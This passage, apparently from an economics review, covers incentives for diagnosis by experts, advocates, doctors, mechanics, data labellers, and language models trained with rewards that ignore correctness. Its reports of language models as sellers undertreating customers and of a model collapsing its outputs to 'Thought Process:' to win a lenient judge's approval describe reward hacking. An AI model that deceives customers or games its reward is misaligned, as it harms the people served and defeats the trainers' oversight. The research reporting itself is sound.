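Hiring two advocates avoids this conflict. One wins a prize if the town widens the road, and the other wins one if it closes the road. When both search, each wins 24% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A prize of about 21 is enough to make each of them search. The town pays 10 on average, which equals the cost of the two searches.

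The advantage depends on the town's inability to pay for evidence directly. If the town could pay 12.5 for each piece, a single neutral investigator would search both sides, and the average payment would also be 10. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision. It argues that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they are hired as advocates for opposing sides.

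It also depends on evidence that the town can recognise. If one mechanic were paid only when the customer chose the expensive repair, and another only when he chose the cheap one, each would recommend their own repair whatever they knew. Their opinions alone would therefore tell him nothing. They could help him only by showing him evidence, such as a pressure test of the old cooler.

### Hidden and forged evidence

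An advocate whose pay depends on winning has a reason to hide anything that hurts her case. This does no harm if each advocate can find only evidence for her own side. But suppose the advocate for widening finds evidence for closing and keeps quiet. Suppose also that evidence for each side exists half the time, and that a search finds it 80% of the time if it exists (which gives the 40% above). Her opponent will then fail to find the hidden evidence one time in five, and the town will miss it.

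If only one advocate has access to the documents, her opponent can't find what she hides, and the town may take her silence as a sign that nothing exists. A duty to hand over documents helps, though somebody has to enforce it. The same problem arises when the opponent is much less able or less well funded.

A single investigator working for a prize is also tempted to hide evidence, and she has no opponent. If she finds evidence on both sides, which happens 16% of the time when she searches both, she can show one piece and win the prize. The town then changes a road it should have left alone. The possibility of hiding evidence is therefore a reason to prefer an investigator on flat pay, who gains nothing by hiding it, but only if something other than money makes her search. It is not a reason to prefer a single investigator working for a prize over two advocates.

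Forgery is more dangerous. An advocate who has searched and found nothing earns nothing by admitting it. If she can forge evidence at no cost and nobody can tell, she wins whenever her opponent has none. Forging then earns her 12.5 on average if her opponent is honest. Both advocates will therefore forge, and the town will learn nothing from either.

Unless a forger is certain to be caught, forging is still better than admitting failure, so the town needs a fine as well as checks. If it exposes half of all forgeries, the fine must be at least 12.5. For a single investigator offered the prize of 62.5, the fine would have to be 62.5, because she has no opponent whose evidence might cancel hers.

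## Laboratory markets with costly diagnosis

At equal markups, a selfish expert should never pay for a diagnosis. Real people may still do so for reasons other than money, and only experiments can show how often. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (revised in February 2026), ran a laboratory market with costly diagnosis with 576 students at the University of Innsbruck. They mainly studied insurance and unreliable diagnoses, but one of their three price schedules had equal markups, so their results also bear on this prediction.

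Half of the students played experts and half played customers, for 24 periods. The computer made new pairs each period, so nobody could build a reputation. A customer had a major problem with probability 0.4, and a cure was worth 150 points to him. The cheap treatment cost the expert 20 and always sold for 60. The expensive one cost 60 and sold for 80, 100 or 120, so at a price of 100 the expert's markup was 40 on either treatment. An expert who sold the cheap treatment to a customer with a major problem had to pay the customer 50 in compensation. In half of the periods, an insurer paid for the treatment in return for a fixed premium.

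In one condition, with 184 of the students, the experts also chose how accurate their diagnosis would be. An accuracy of 50%, no better than tossing a coin, was free. Perfect accuracy cost 10 points, and each step towards it cost more than the one before. The customer decided whether to go to the expert without seeing the accuracy the expert had chosen.

### How much experts bought

The table compares the experts' choices with what each level of accuracy was worth. The third column shows how much total surplus rises if the expert follows the diagnosis instead of selling everyone the expensive treatment, the better of the two guesses.

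| Accuracy | Cost | Gain in total surplus | Selfish expert's profit at equal markups | Share of choices without insurance | Share of choices with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 16% | 21% |
| 60% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 31.6 | 4% | 6% |
| 70% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 32.4 | 18% | 16% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 6.8 | 32.4 | 29% | 26% |
| 90% | 6.4 | 10.8 | 31.6 | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 10 | 14.0 | 30 | 14% | 13% |

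When markups are equal, a perfect diagnosis lowers a selfish expert's profit by exactly its cost, and a less accurate one is hardly better for her. At 80% accuracy, she pays 3.6 for the diagnosis and can expect to lose another 4 in compensation to customers whose major problems she missed.

A selfish expert should therefore buy no diagnostic accuracy when markups are equal or when the expensive treatment has the larger markup. If all experts were selfish, two thirds of their decisions would have been to buy nothing. Without insurance, the actual share was 16%. Even if all of those decisions fell in periods with equal markups, experts in such periods bought some accuracy more than half of the time, although it could only lower their profit.

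Conscience explains some of this, but not how much diagnosis experts bought. On these two price schedules, an expert who cares enough about the customer to pay for any diagnosis should buy a perfect one, and anyone who cares less should buy nothing. Yet without insurance, 69% of all choices lay in between. The third schedule, which favours the cheap treatment, does give selfish experts a reason to choose 80%, but it applied in only a third of the periods. At least half of the choices on the other two schedules must therefore have been in between, which the theory rules out.

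Concern for the customer is an even weaker explanation in the insured periods, when the customer gains nothing from a diagnosis on those two schedules. Experts bought significantly less diagnosis, but the average fell by only 0.29 points. Perhaps some cared about the insurer's money, or did not notice that the diagnosis had become useless to the customer. It seems more likely that many thought an expert ought to take a reasonable look. That would fit Holmström's remark that workers need a financial incentive only for effort beyond some base level.

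If the experts had followed every diagnosis that was at least 70% accurate, the diagnoses they bought without insurance would have captured about 45% of the gain from perfect diagnosis. Theory predicts that selfish experts with equal markups would capture none of that gain.

### Equal markups against the other prices

Experts spent the least on diagnosis when markups were equal. The averages below are calculated from the regression estimates of Balafoutas and colleagues and cover periods with and without insurance.

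| Price of expensive treatment | Markup on cheap / expensive | What a selfish expert should spend without insurance | What experts spent on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 / 20 | 3.6 | 3.80 |
| 100 | 40 / 40 | 0 | 3.56 |
| 120 | 40 / 60 | 0 | 4.07 |

The order of these results does not match the theory. Diagnosis is profitable only under the first schedule, where the expensive price is 80. An expert who buys and follows an 80% diagnosis then earns 23.6, compared with 20 from either guess. At equal markups, the same diagnosis lowers her profit from 40 to 32.4. The gain from diagnosis is therefore 11.2 points higher under the first schedule, yet average spending differed by only 0.24 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

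The clear difference is that experts spent about half a point more on diagnosis when prices favoured the expensive treatment than when markups were equal, a statistically significant gap. They did so even though diagnosis was least profitable under those prices. One possible reason is that people are more generous when they are earning more than the other person. Without insurance, an expert who sells the expensive treatment for 120 earns 60 while the customer gains 30. At equal markups, she earns 40 and he gains 50.

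The experimenters had measured this sort of generosity beforehand. In an online test, each student made ten choices, such as whether to take 8 points and give a stranger 13 or take 10 points each. These choices measure how much weight a person puts on a stranger's money when he has less than the stranger and when he has more. Among the experts who could buy accuracy, the average weight was 0.17 when they had less and 0.33 when they had more. Both are below the 0.42 at which, in theory, an expert will pay for a diagnosis when markups are equal.

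Experts who put more weight on others' earnings when they themselves were earning less bought significantly more accuracy. An expert with a weight of one half spent about 0.6 points more than one with a weight of one sixth. The weight experts put on others' earnings when they were ahead had a positive but statistically insignificant effect. Balafoutas and colleagues find this unsurprising because experts were usually behind. On average, experts took home €14.41 and customers €22.26.

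Spending also fell by about one point from the first period to the last. Some early purchases may therefore have come from inexperience, and spending might have ended closer to the prediction in a longer experiment.

### Experts who received the diagnosis anyway

In the other two conditions, every expert received a diagnosis and the computer deducted its cost. These experts couldn't shirk, so their choices show only what people do with information they already have. They followed a perfect diagnosis 77% of the time and one that was 70% accurate 70% of the time. (An expert who sold everybody the expensive treatment would appear to follow a perfect diagnosis 40% of the time, whenever the problem happened to be major.)

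According to the regression estimates, experts with equal markups followed a perfect diagnosis roughly three quarters of the time, although they earned nothing extra by ignoring it. Equal pay left a good deal of mistreatment even when diagnosis required no effort.

People are less honest when lying pays. In *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) gave experts a free diagnosis and let them set a price after seeing it, so an expert could charge more by calling a mild problem severe. About 60% of experts exaggerated when they saw a mild case, and only about 5% never lied.

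### What the Innsbruck design leaves open

Because of the compensation payment, experts were never quite indifferent between the treatments at equal markups. The expensive treatment earned them 40 for certain, while the cheap one earned 40 if it worked and lost them 10 if it failed. In their companion model, Balafoutas and colleagues show that a selfish expert with an unreliable diagnosis sells everybody the expensive treatment at equal markups. If a diagnosis that is 80% accurate points to a minor problem, there is still a one in seven chance that the problem is major, so she would expect to pay about 7 points in compensation if she sold the cheap treatment. She would therefore ignore the diagnosis even after paying for it. In the model, a somewhat higher markup on the cheap treatment is better because it offsets this risk.

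The threat of having to pay compensation may also have encouraged experts to pay for an accurate diagnosis, because those who wanted to offer the cheap treatment needed one to do so safely. Spending on diagnosis at equal markups could well have been lower without this threat, but the experiment has no condition that removes it.

The work was also unusually easy. An expert bought a diagnosis by choosing from a list, and a perfect one cost 12.5 cents, at 1.25 cents a point. Real diagnosis can mean spending an afternoon under a car or reading a long file when tired. Giving up a few cents takes less conscience than doing dull work, so this setting favours diligence. The subjects were students in one city, and experienced mechanics or doctors may have stronger or weaker professional habits.

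### Experts who can charge for better accuracy

*Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports an experiment in which customers paid for accuracy, whereas the Innsbruck experts paid for it out of their own profit. The 300 online participants were split into groups in which three experts competed for three customers over 25 rounds. Two experts in each group diagnosed correctly half of the time and the third did so 75% of the time, but customers couldn't tell which was which.

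After ten rounds, each expert could pay 10 points a round to raise her accuracy to 90%. If she did, the price of each of her treatments rose by 10, and customers could see that she had paid. In some groups she paid to improve her own skill, and in others to rent an algorithmic aid whose advice she could ignore.

Experts made the purchase 64% of the time in both versions. In the skill version, the share started at about 80% and declined, although theory predicts that experts would always make the purchase. Customers covered the fee, so the experts' reluctance can't be the usual unwillingness to pay for a diagnosis.

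Declining to buy the algorithm was not always wasteful. At equal markups, a customer of an honest but unskilled expert expects to gain 40 if the expert declines and 57 if the expert buys, even after the higher price. A customer of a skilled expert expects to gain 57 either way. The loss therefore comes from unskilled experts, who declined the algorithm 27% of the time when it was on offer. Skilled experts declined it 55% of the time. Erlei and Meub argue that some of them did so to show customers that they did not need help.

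A second experiment, with 312 participants and a fee of 12, supports that explanation. When the algorithm first became available, 90% of unskilled experts and 52% of skilled ones rented it. In a version with only one round left, where a reputation would have been useless, the shares were 79% and 67%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The unskilled experts who declined to rent the algorithm may have noticed that renting it didn't meaningfully increase the number of customers an expert attracted. Customers could see whether an expert had rented the algorithm, but not whether she used it. On average, they estimated about a 30% chance that an expert would rent it and then not use it.

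Buying better diagnostic accuracy also made little difference to experts' honesty. Across the first experiment, experts with equal markups planned to undertreat 11% of the customers they had diagnosed with a major problem and to overtreat 48% of those they had diagnosed with a minor one. The market's efficiency rose only from 61% of the possible gains to between 63% and 65%, partly because customers gain little from an accurate diagnosis if the expert ignores it.

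Balafoutas and colleagues present their study as the first controlled evidence on experts' decisions to become informed. That claim seems too strong, since Erlei and Meub cite a 2017 laboratory experiment by Schneider and Bizer in which skilled experts invested less than theory predicts. Price competition also lowered welfare in that experiment, as it does in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model.

### Language models as sellers

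In two recent studies, language models play the expert and receive a free, perfectly accurate diagnosis of every customer. They can misreport it but have no work to skip, so the studies test only honesty.

Erlei instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, to maximise the expert's payoff when selling to human customers. The treatments cost 2 and 6 to provide, and customers could verify which one they received. In one version, the model also saw 300 records of human experts' prices and human customers' choices. It then set prices of 4 and 8, a markup of 2 on each treatment.

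With those prices, the model attracted 67% of the customers, about as many as human experts had. It then sold every customer the cheap treatment, including those with a major problem, although it earned nothing extra for this. This is a cleaner test of an indifferent model than the one-off GPT-5.1 markets described earlier. About 30% of human experts in the same kind of market planned to cheat at least one of their four customers, but their market still achieved 65% of the maximum income, against 43% for the model's.

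In the later simulations by Erlei and Meub, copies of GPT-5.1 also traded with each other for 16 rounds. Where customers could verify the treatment but not recognise individual experts, the models undertreated 97% of customers with a major problem when told to maximise their own payoff, and all of them when given no objective. People in the comparable laboratory market undertreated 53%. Cheating was usually more profitable in the model markets because the cheap treatment had the larger markup, so these results are weaker evidence about indifference than Erlei's.

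As in the one-off markets, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Telling the models to maximise the joint payoff cut undertreatment to 3%. Telling them to care only about fairness cut it below 1%, but they then overtreated many customers with minor problems, much as human sellers who dislike unequal payoffs do. The results without an objective are harder to interpret, because the prompt still told the models to act as participants and find a strategy for the game, which may have led them to play for money.

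Customers who can see such prompts can use them to choose an expert. In another part of Erlei's study, human experts could delegate their decisions to Claude and pick its objective. Without any rule on verifiability or liability, the market achieved 52% of its maximum income when the objectives were hidden and 74% when customers could read them. Many customers moved to experts whose model was maximising the joint payoff. The disclosures in the experiment were always true, but customers outside the laboratory would need a way to check that the model is following the disclosed objective.

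## Doctors, mechanics and data labellers on flat pay

In the Innsbruck laboratory, a perfect diagnosis cost the expert 12.5 cents. A salaried doctor needs time and attention all day to examine every patient properly, and she earns the same if she doesn't bother. In *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) studied such doctors in rural India alongside private practitioners who live on fees. Some doctors hold a salaried public post and also run a private clinic, and the study's most useful comparison is between their work in the two jobs.

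The patients in the study were actors presenting symptoms the researchers had chosen, so the researchers knew the right treatment in advance. The researchers also had a checklist of what a careful doctor would ask and examine, so they could measure the doctor's work separately from the recommendation, which is rarely possible with data on outcomes. A doctor who asked nothing but happened to prescribe the right drug would score badly on the checklist and well on treatment.

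Doctors who had both a public post and a private clinic did better on every measure of quality in the clinic. They had the same training and knowledge in both places, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. Effort also seems to have made up for missing skill in the wider comparison between public and private providers. Most private providers had no medical qualification, but they completed more of the checklist than public providers and recommended the correct treatment equally often.

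Das and colleagues also found that public salaries were uncorrelated with the quality of care. That fits the theory, in which raising equal markups does not increase diligence, but the support is weak because public salaries tend to follow rank and seniority. In the private clinics, providers who charged more completed more of the checklist and gave the correct treatment more often, but they also gave more unnecessary treatment.

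### What else differs between the two jobs

The private clinic differs from the public post in more than how the doctor is paid. A private patient who feels brushed off can go elsewhere next time. He can't judge the diagnosis, but he can see whether the doctor asked questions and took her time. Fees may therefore reward visible diligence even though they don't depend on whether the diagnosis is right.

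A short consultation at a public clinic may also reflect workload rather than idleness, because when there is a queue, every extra minute with one patient takes time from another. A private doctor who sells medicines has a reason to prescribe more of them, and perhaps to ask more questions first, because patients accept a long prescription more easily after a thorough examination.

Doctors who own a clinic as well as holding a public post may gain by putting little effort into the public post, since patients who can afford it will then follow them to the clinic. This would make their public work worse than a salary alone would. The comparison across all providers is less affected by this problem, but it compares different people. The Indian results are good evidence that doctors often know how to do more than they do, but much weaker evidence of how much of the shortfall the salary causes.

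### Mechanics who miss planted faults

Garages are not on flat pay, since they earn money from the repairs they recommend, but they are useful to study because a researcher can plant a fault in a car and see whether anybody finds it. The economist Henry Schneider (not the Schneider who restated Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model) did this in a field experiment published in 2012. His car had a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light, and he asked each garage for a thorough inspection.

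Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) report Schneider's results in a survey of experiments on credence goods. Mechanics missed at least one of the three faults in about 80% of the 91 visits and proposed completely unnecessary repairs in about 30%. A blog post, *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), gives separate counts for 40 garages. Schneider had told them that the car sometimes didn't start, but only 27 reported the loose cable. Only 11 mentioned the coolant. Ten recommended costly and plainly unnecessary work, such as a new battery or starter motor.

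Planted faults help to separate poor diagnosis from overselling. A mechanic who wants to sell repairs has no reason to hide a real fault she could charge to fix, so a missed fault suggests a poor inspection. An unnecessary starter motor is harder to interpret, because a mechanic who overlooked the cable may believe the starter has failed.

Rasch and Waibel (2015) note in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* that garages with more free capacity were more likely to recommend a repair to Schneider. This may be overselling, since an idle garage needs the work, but its mechanics also have more time to look for faults.

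A poor inspection could come from lack of skill or lack of effort. Balafoutas and colleagues cite Schneider's result as an example of mechanics being unable to find all the faults. That is hard to believe when the fault is low coolant or a missing tail-light, which anyone can find by walking round the car. Some mechanics may have noticed a small fault and not thought it worth mentioning, but lack of effort seems more likely to explain most of the misses.

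Schneider also varied whether the garage could expect repeat business. On some visits he had moving boxes in the back and said he was leaving town, and on others he gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular mechanic. The prospect of repeat business improved neither the diagnosis nor the repair recommendations, but it lowered the average diagnosis fee from $59.75 to $37.70. The higher fee therefore didn't buy a better inspection, as one would expect when the garage collects the fee whatever it finds. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fee, because the hope of repeat business could have raised effort on the visits where the fee was low.

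A Canadian test in which a loose cable was the only fault gave worse results. CTV News reports that the Automobile Protection Association, which ran the test with a CTV programme, took two cars to 19 garages. Six found and tightened the cable. Four missed it but did no unnecessary work, so at least those four had failed to diagnose the fault rather than tried to sell something. The other nine recommended or carried out unnecessary repairs.

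Researchers can also isolate dishonesty by making the diagnosis trivial. Kerschbamer, Sutter and colleagues had customers take computers with a faulty memory module to 61 Austrian repair shops. The fault produced an unambiguous error message, so any competent technician could identify it. The average bill was €70, but it rose to €129 when the customer said he needed it for an insurance claim. Most of the difference came from inflated working time and the rest from unnecessary repairs, which occurred only when the customer mentioned insurance.

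When the fault was hard to misdiagnose, computer shops made no unnecessary repairs for customers who seemed to be paying the bill themselves. The comparison with garages is loose, but it suggests that some of the unnecessary starter motors came from mechanics who had never found the cable.

### Paying for repairs and checking inspections

Employers can respond to weak inspections by paying for results or by watching the work. Jackson and Schneider (2015) compared the two in *Checklists and Worker Behavior*, a study of an American chain of 11 repair shops. Mechanics who worked mainly on commission handled 61% of visits, and their commission averaged 17.6% of the revenue they generated. Others earned an hourly wage or a "flat rate", which in this trade means a fixed sum for each hour of labour billed to customers. A flat rate therefore still rewards a mechanic for recommending longer jobs.

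In three of the shops, the owner asked mechanics to fill in an inspection checklist for as many cars as they comfortably could, and supervisors collected the lists. Over about a month, mechanics went from using no checklists to using them on 30% of cars, and revenue per car rose by 22% relative to the other shops. The mechanics did more repairs and worked longer hours. When the supervisors stopped collecting the lists, the mechanics stopped using them at once and revenue fell back to its old level.

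The mechanics had little reason to keep using the checklists. Each extra week of checklists earned the firm $317 per mechanic after parts and wages. A mechanic received about $55 for about three and a half extra hours of work, or $15.84 an hour, slightly less than her usual $16.23. Unlike equal markups, commission gives her some reason to look for faults, but her share of the gain is too small to make a thorough inspection worthwhile.

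Raising the commission by one percentage point increased revenue by 12.9%, but mechanics neither did more repairs nor worked longer hours. They shifted towards more expensive repairs. Jackson and Schneider measured revenue and not what the cars needed, so some of the additional work may have been unnecessary, whether it followed higher commissions or checks on inspections. The firm also didn't choose at random whose commission to raise. Still, the results fit the concern raised by the theory, because higher commissions changed which repairs mechanics sold, while checking the inspection got them to do more of the inspection.

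Checklists don't always have such effects. Jackson and Schneider recount a study of eight hospitals where surgical complications and deaths fell by about 40% after staff adopted a safety checklist, together with training and team building. When a government policy made checklists compulsory in Canadian hospitals, other researchers found no meaningful improvement. A supervisor who collects a completed list knows that somebody ticked the boxes, but not whether they did the checks.

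### People who label data for AI systems

Data labelling comes closer to equal markups than medicine or car repair. To train a language model, companies often ask people to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. An annotator who earns the same fee for either choice has no financial reason to mark the wrong one, but also has no financial reason to read the answers.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for good work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bonuses improved quality only on tasks where workers could do better by trying harder, and only if the bonus was large enough to notice. The exact standard a worker had to meet mattered less. Bonuses may therefore do little for some preference labels, because the choice between two answers is sometimes mainly a matter of taste, and rereading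 them won't make labellers agree.

Ho and colleagues also found that workers believed a customer might withhold their basic pay if the work was poor enough. Nominally flat pay on such a site therefore includes a weak penalty for obvious carelessness. Comparing it with a bonus probably understates how much effort would fall if workers were certain of being paid for whatever they submitted.

More recent work on preference annotators uses test questions with known answers, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 annotators each completed nine tasks, two of which were tests. Annotators received a bonus if they got both tests right. Half had tests made from real preference questions, and the others had "instructed" questions.

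In both groups, annotators who passed the tests were more accurate on the other seven tasks. The real questions separated careful annotators from careless ones better than the instructed questions did, probably in part because an instructed question is easier to recognise as a test.

That result makes golden questions useful for choosing whose labels to trust. We can't tell from it whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. Careful people would pass more tests and label more accurately even if the bonus had no effect on them. To measure the bonus's effect, an experimenter would have to give some annotators the same tasks for a fixed fee.

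With only two tests, many careful workers also lose the bonus and many careless ones collect it. On questions with two possible answers, an annotator who is right 80% of the time passes both tests 64% of the time, while one who tosses a coin passes both 25% of the time. With 100 tests and a pass mark of 70, the careful annotator passes more than 99% of the time and the coin-tosser about once in 25,000 attempts.

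*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) works out this kind of contract in theory. The employer compares an annotator's labels with reference labels and pays more if the average agreement passes a threshold. Someone who makes no effort agrees about half the time, and agreement rises with effort. The employer sets the threshold slightly below the agreement expected from the effort he wants, so an annotator who makes that effort rarely misses it through bad luck. Quadrupling the number of comparisons cuts her chance of missing it by a little more than half. The contract needs many comparisons per person, so it suits a company with long-term annotators better than one that hires strangers for nine tasks each.

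### When chance decides what the expert earns

Salaries resemble equal markups, but health services don't assign doctors to them at random. Doctors who choose a secure salaried post may differ from those who open a clinic in how hard they like to work and how much they care about patients who cannot pay. Following the same doctor between two jobs removes these differences, but the jobs themselves still differ.

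A 2014 field experiment by Lu, which Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, randomly varied whether doctors had a financial stake in what they prescribed. Some doctors learned that the patient would buy any prescribed drugs from them, and others that he would buy them elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the money wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while doctors with no stake treated the two groups alike.

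That is strong evidence that removing the stake removes a reason to mislead. Prescription prices give little evidence about whether flat pay also removes the reason to work, because a doctor can write a cheap prescription after a careful examination or after none.

Professional norms are a natural explanation for why doctors and mechanics on the job do some diagnosis that nobody pays them for. These norms may not make experts more honest in general. When 96 car mechanics played the laboratory market that students had played, they overtreated more than the students at first, though the difference faded with repetition. Norms may have more influence on how much inspection experts consider normal. In the garages Jackson and Schneider studied, mechanics were already inspecting cars before anyone gave them a checklist, and they went back to inspecting cars as they had before once supervisors stopped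 collecting the lists.

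## Training runs in which the reward ignores the answer

What doctors and mechanics earn depends at least partly on their advice, because dissatisfied customers can complain or leave. Researchers training a language model can give it the same reward for every answer, repeat the run many times and measure how its accuracy changes.

A language model gives every possible answer some probability. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of answers that earn higher rewards.

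### Why a constant reward teaches nothing

Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a question, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is the sum of π(*y*)*r*(*y*) over all possible answers. The policy gradient is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise that sum fastest:

Σ *r*(*y*)∇π(*y*)

Here ∇π(*y*) is the change in the probability of *y* as the parameters move. If every answer earns the same reward *b*, the gradient is *b*Σ∇π(*y*). The probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero and the gradient is zero, as in Holmström's model of a worker on a constant wage. Raising *b* doesn't change this, just as raising the markup equally on every repair gives a mechanic no reason to favor one over another.

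In practice, the trainer estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. Suppose a model reviewing a program answers "fine" 70% of the time and "bug" 30% of the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of "fine". If both answers earn a reward of 1, each sampled "fine" raises the parameter by 0.3 and each sampled "bug" lowers it by 0.7, in units of the step size. The increases are more frequent but smaller, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If the program has a bug and only "bug" earns 1, the average change is −0.21, and the model gradually learns to answer "bug".

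The pushes cancel only on average, so with this simple method a constant reward still makes the model drift a little at random. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the drift. It samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't change the model.

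In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 0 for every answer, and the model learned nothing. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that groups of attempts that all get the same reward are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, for example when a question is so easy that every attempt succeeds.

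A reward can also ignore correctness by accident. Gupta and Joshi explain that if a checker's errors are random, the speed of learning depends on the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A rater who approves 70% of both therefore teaches the model nothing about correctness. But a model can still learn a lot from a poor checker. In one study they describe, the trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half of the questions, the model stopped learning.

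### Adding a cost for each token

Long reasoning uses a lot of computation, so a trainer may deduct a little reward, say 0.0002, for each token. The model can either think for 1,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or guess in 10 tokens and be right half the time.

| What the model does | Token cost | Net reward if every answer earns 1 | Average net reward if only right answers earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
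| Thinks | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Guesses | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.498 |

When every answer gets the same reward, guessing nets 0.198 more than thinking, which is exactly the extra amount deducted for thinking. Training therefore makes thinking rarer, and accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%. When only right answers get the reward, thinking nets 0.202 more than guessing, and training makes thinking more common.

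A constant reward can fail in two ways. If there is no penalty for using tokens, the model doesn't learn, so one that already thinks carefully will keep doing so and its accuracy would stay level. With a token penalty, the model learns to shirk, and its accuracy would fall as its answers got shorter. Neither case encourages honesty, because once the model has used the 1,000 tokens, it receives 0.8 whether or not it reports what it found.

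With GRPO, even a tiny token cost can teach shirking. If a group contains two careful answers and two guesses, flat pay gives the careful answers an advantage of −1 and the guesses an advantage of 1. Cutting the token cost to a hundredth leaves these advantages almost unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. A mechanic who loses only a cent by inspecting a car may well inspect it anyway, but a model trained this way gets the full push towards guessing. (Some versions of the method leave out the division, and then a small cost gives only a small push.)

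Rewarding only right answers encourages thinking only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for extra tokens. In the example, thinking takes 990 extra tokens and raises the chance of being right by 40 percentage points, so guessing again has the higher expected reward once the penalty per token exceeds about 0.0004. At the original penalty, thinking lowers the expected reward on any question where it would raise accuracy by less than about 20 percentage points.

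Models also learn to skip the work when a judge accepts empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge, itself a language model, often approved answers that contained only a phrase such as "Thought Process:". By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of that phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. These rewards depended on what the model wrote, but the model could earn them without solving anything, probably more reliably than by trying.

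### Rewards drawn by chance

A reward can be independent of the answer without being constant. In random-reward training, a coin flip decides whether each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. Right and wrong answers get the same reward on average, so the expected gradient is again zero. But a group usually contains some answers that got 1 and some that got 0, so the individual updates are not zero.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. They compare two hypothetical training runs with the same starting model, questions and random draws, but different answer keys. The training procedure never uses the key, so both runs produce the same answers, rewards and updates at every step and end with identical models.

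The theorem covers training but not the choice of which trained model to keep. If researchers train eight models and use the answer key to pick the best, they bring in up to three bits of information about the key. Even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

The theorem also allows the model to change. For any group of answers, swapping the winners and losers reverses the update, so each step is as likely as its opposite, but opposite steps can have unequal effects. If a model says "fine" 90% of the time, raising the log-odds by one unit takes it to 96%, and lowering them by one unit takes it to 77%. The average is about 86%, so in this simple case random steps make the model's usual answer less likely on average. Mao and colleagues show that in general the average effect can be in either direction, depending on the model and the questions.

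### Scores that rose anyway

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards sometimes raised scores a great deal, even though such rewards contain no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
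|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding answers at random with probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1% instead of 50%, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points in each case.

GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. The improvement from random rewards therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be right. Random rewards also generally failed on other models. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 gained little or got worse.

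Much of the Qwen model's gain came from writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to write out the supposed results itself. It was right 61% of the time when it did this and much less often when it used words alone. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

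So the model already had a method that worked better than its usual mix of methods, and random rewards somehow made it use that method more often. This explains a good part of the gain, but not why random updates should favour a good method over a bad one.

### Does clipping explain it?

Shao and colleagues investigated whether clipping explains why a model can improve when the reward ignores its answers. Clipping is a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. In their main comparison, the run with clipping improved and the runs without it did not. Their February 2026 revision attributes the improvement to this bias.

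In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment several times and found that the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the training signal was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the signal. In an earlier set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, no token reached the clipping limit, yet some of the randomly rewarded models still made large gains. Shao and colleagues themselves report that, with other random seeds, models trained without clipping improved or declined by chance.

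Clipping is therefore not necessary for the gains, but it does make the model's outputs less varied and can keep a run stable. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model further trained on another model's reasoning went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed around step 150.

### Does memorisation explain it?

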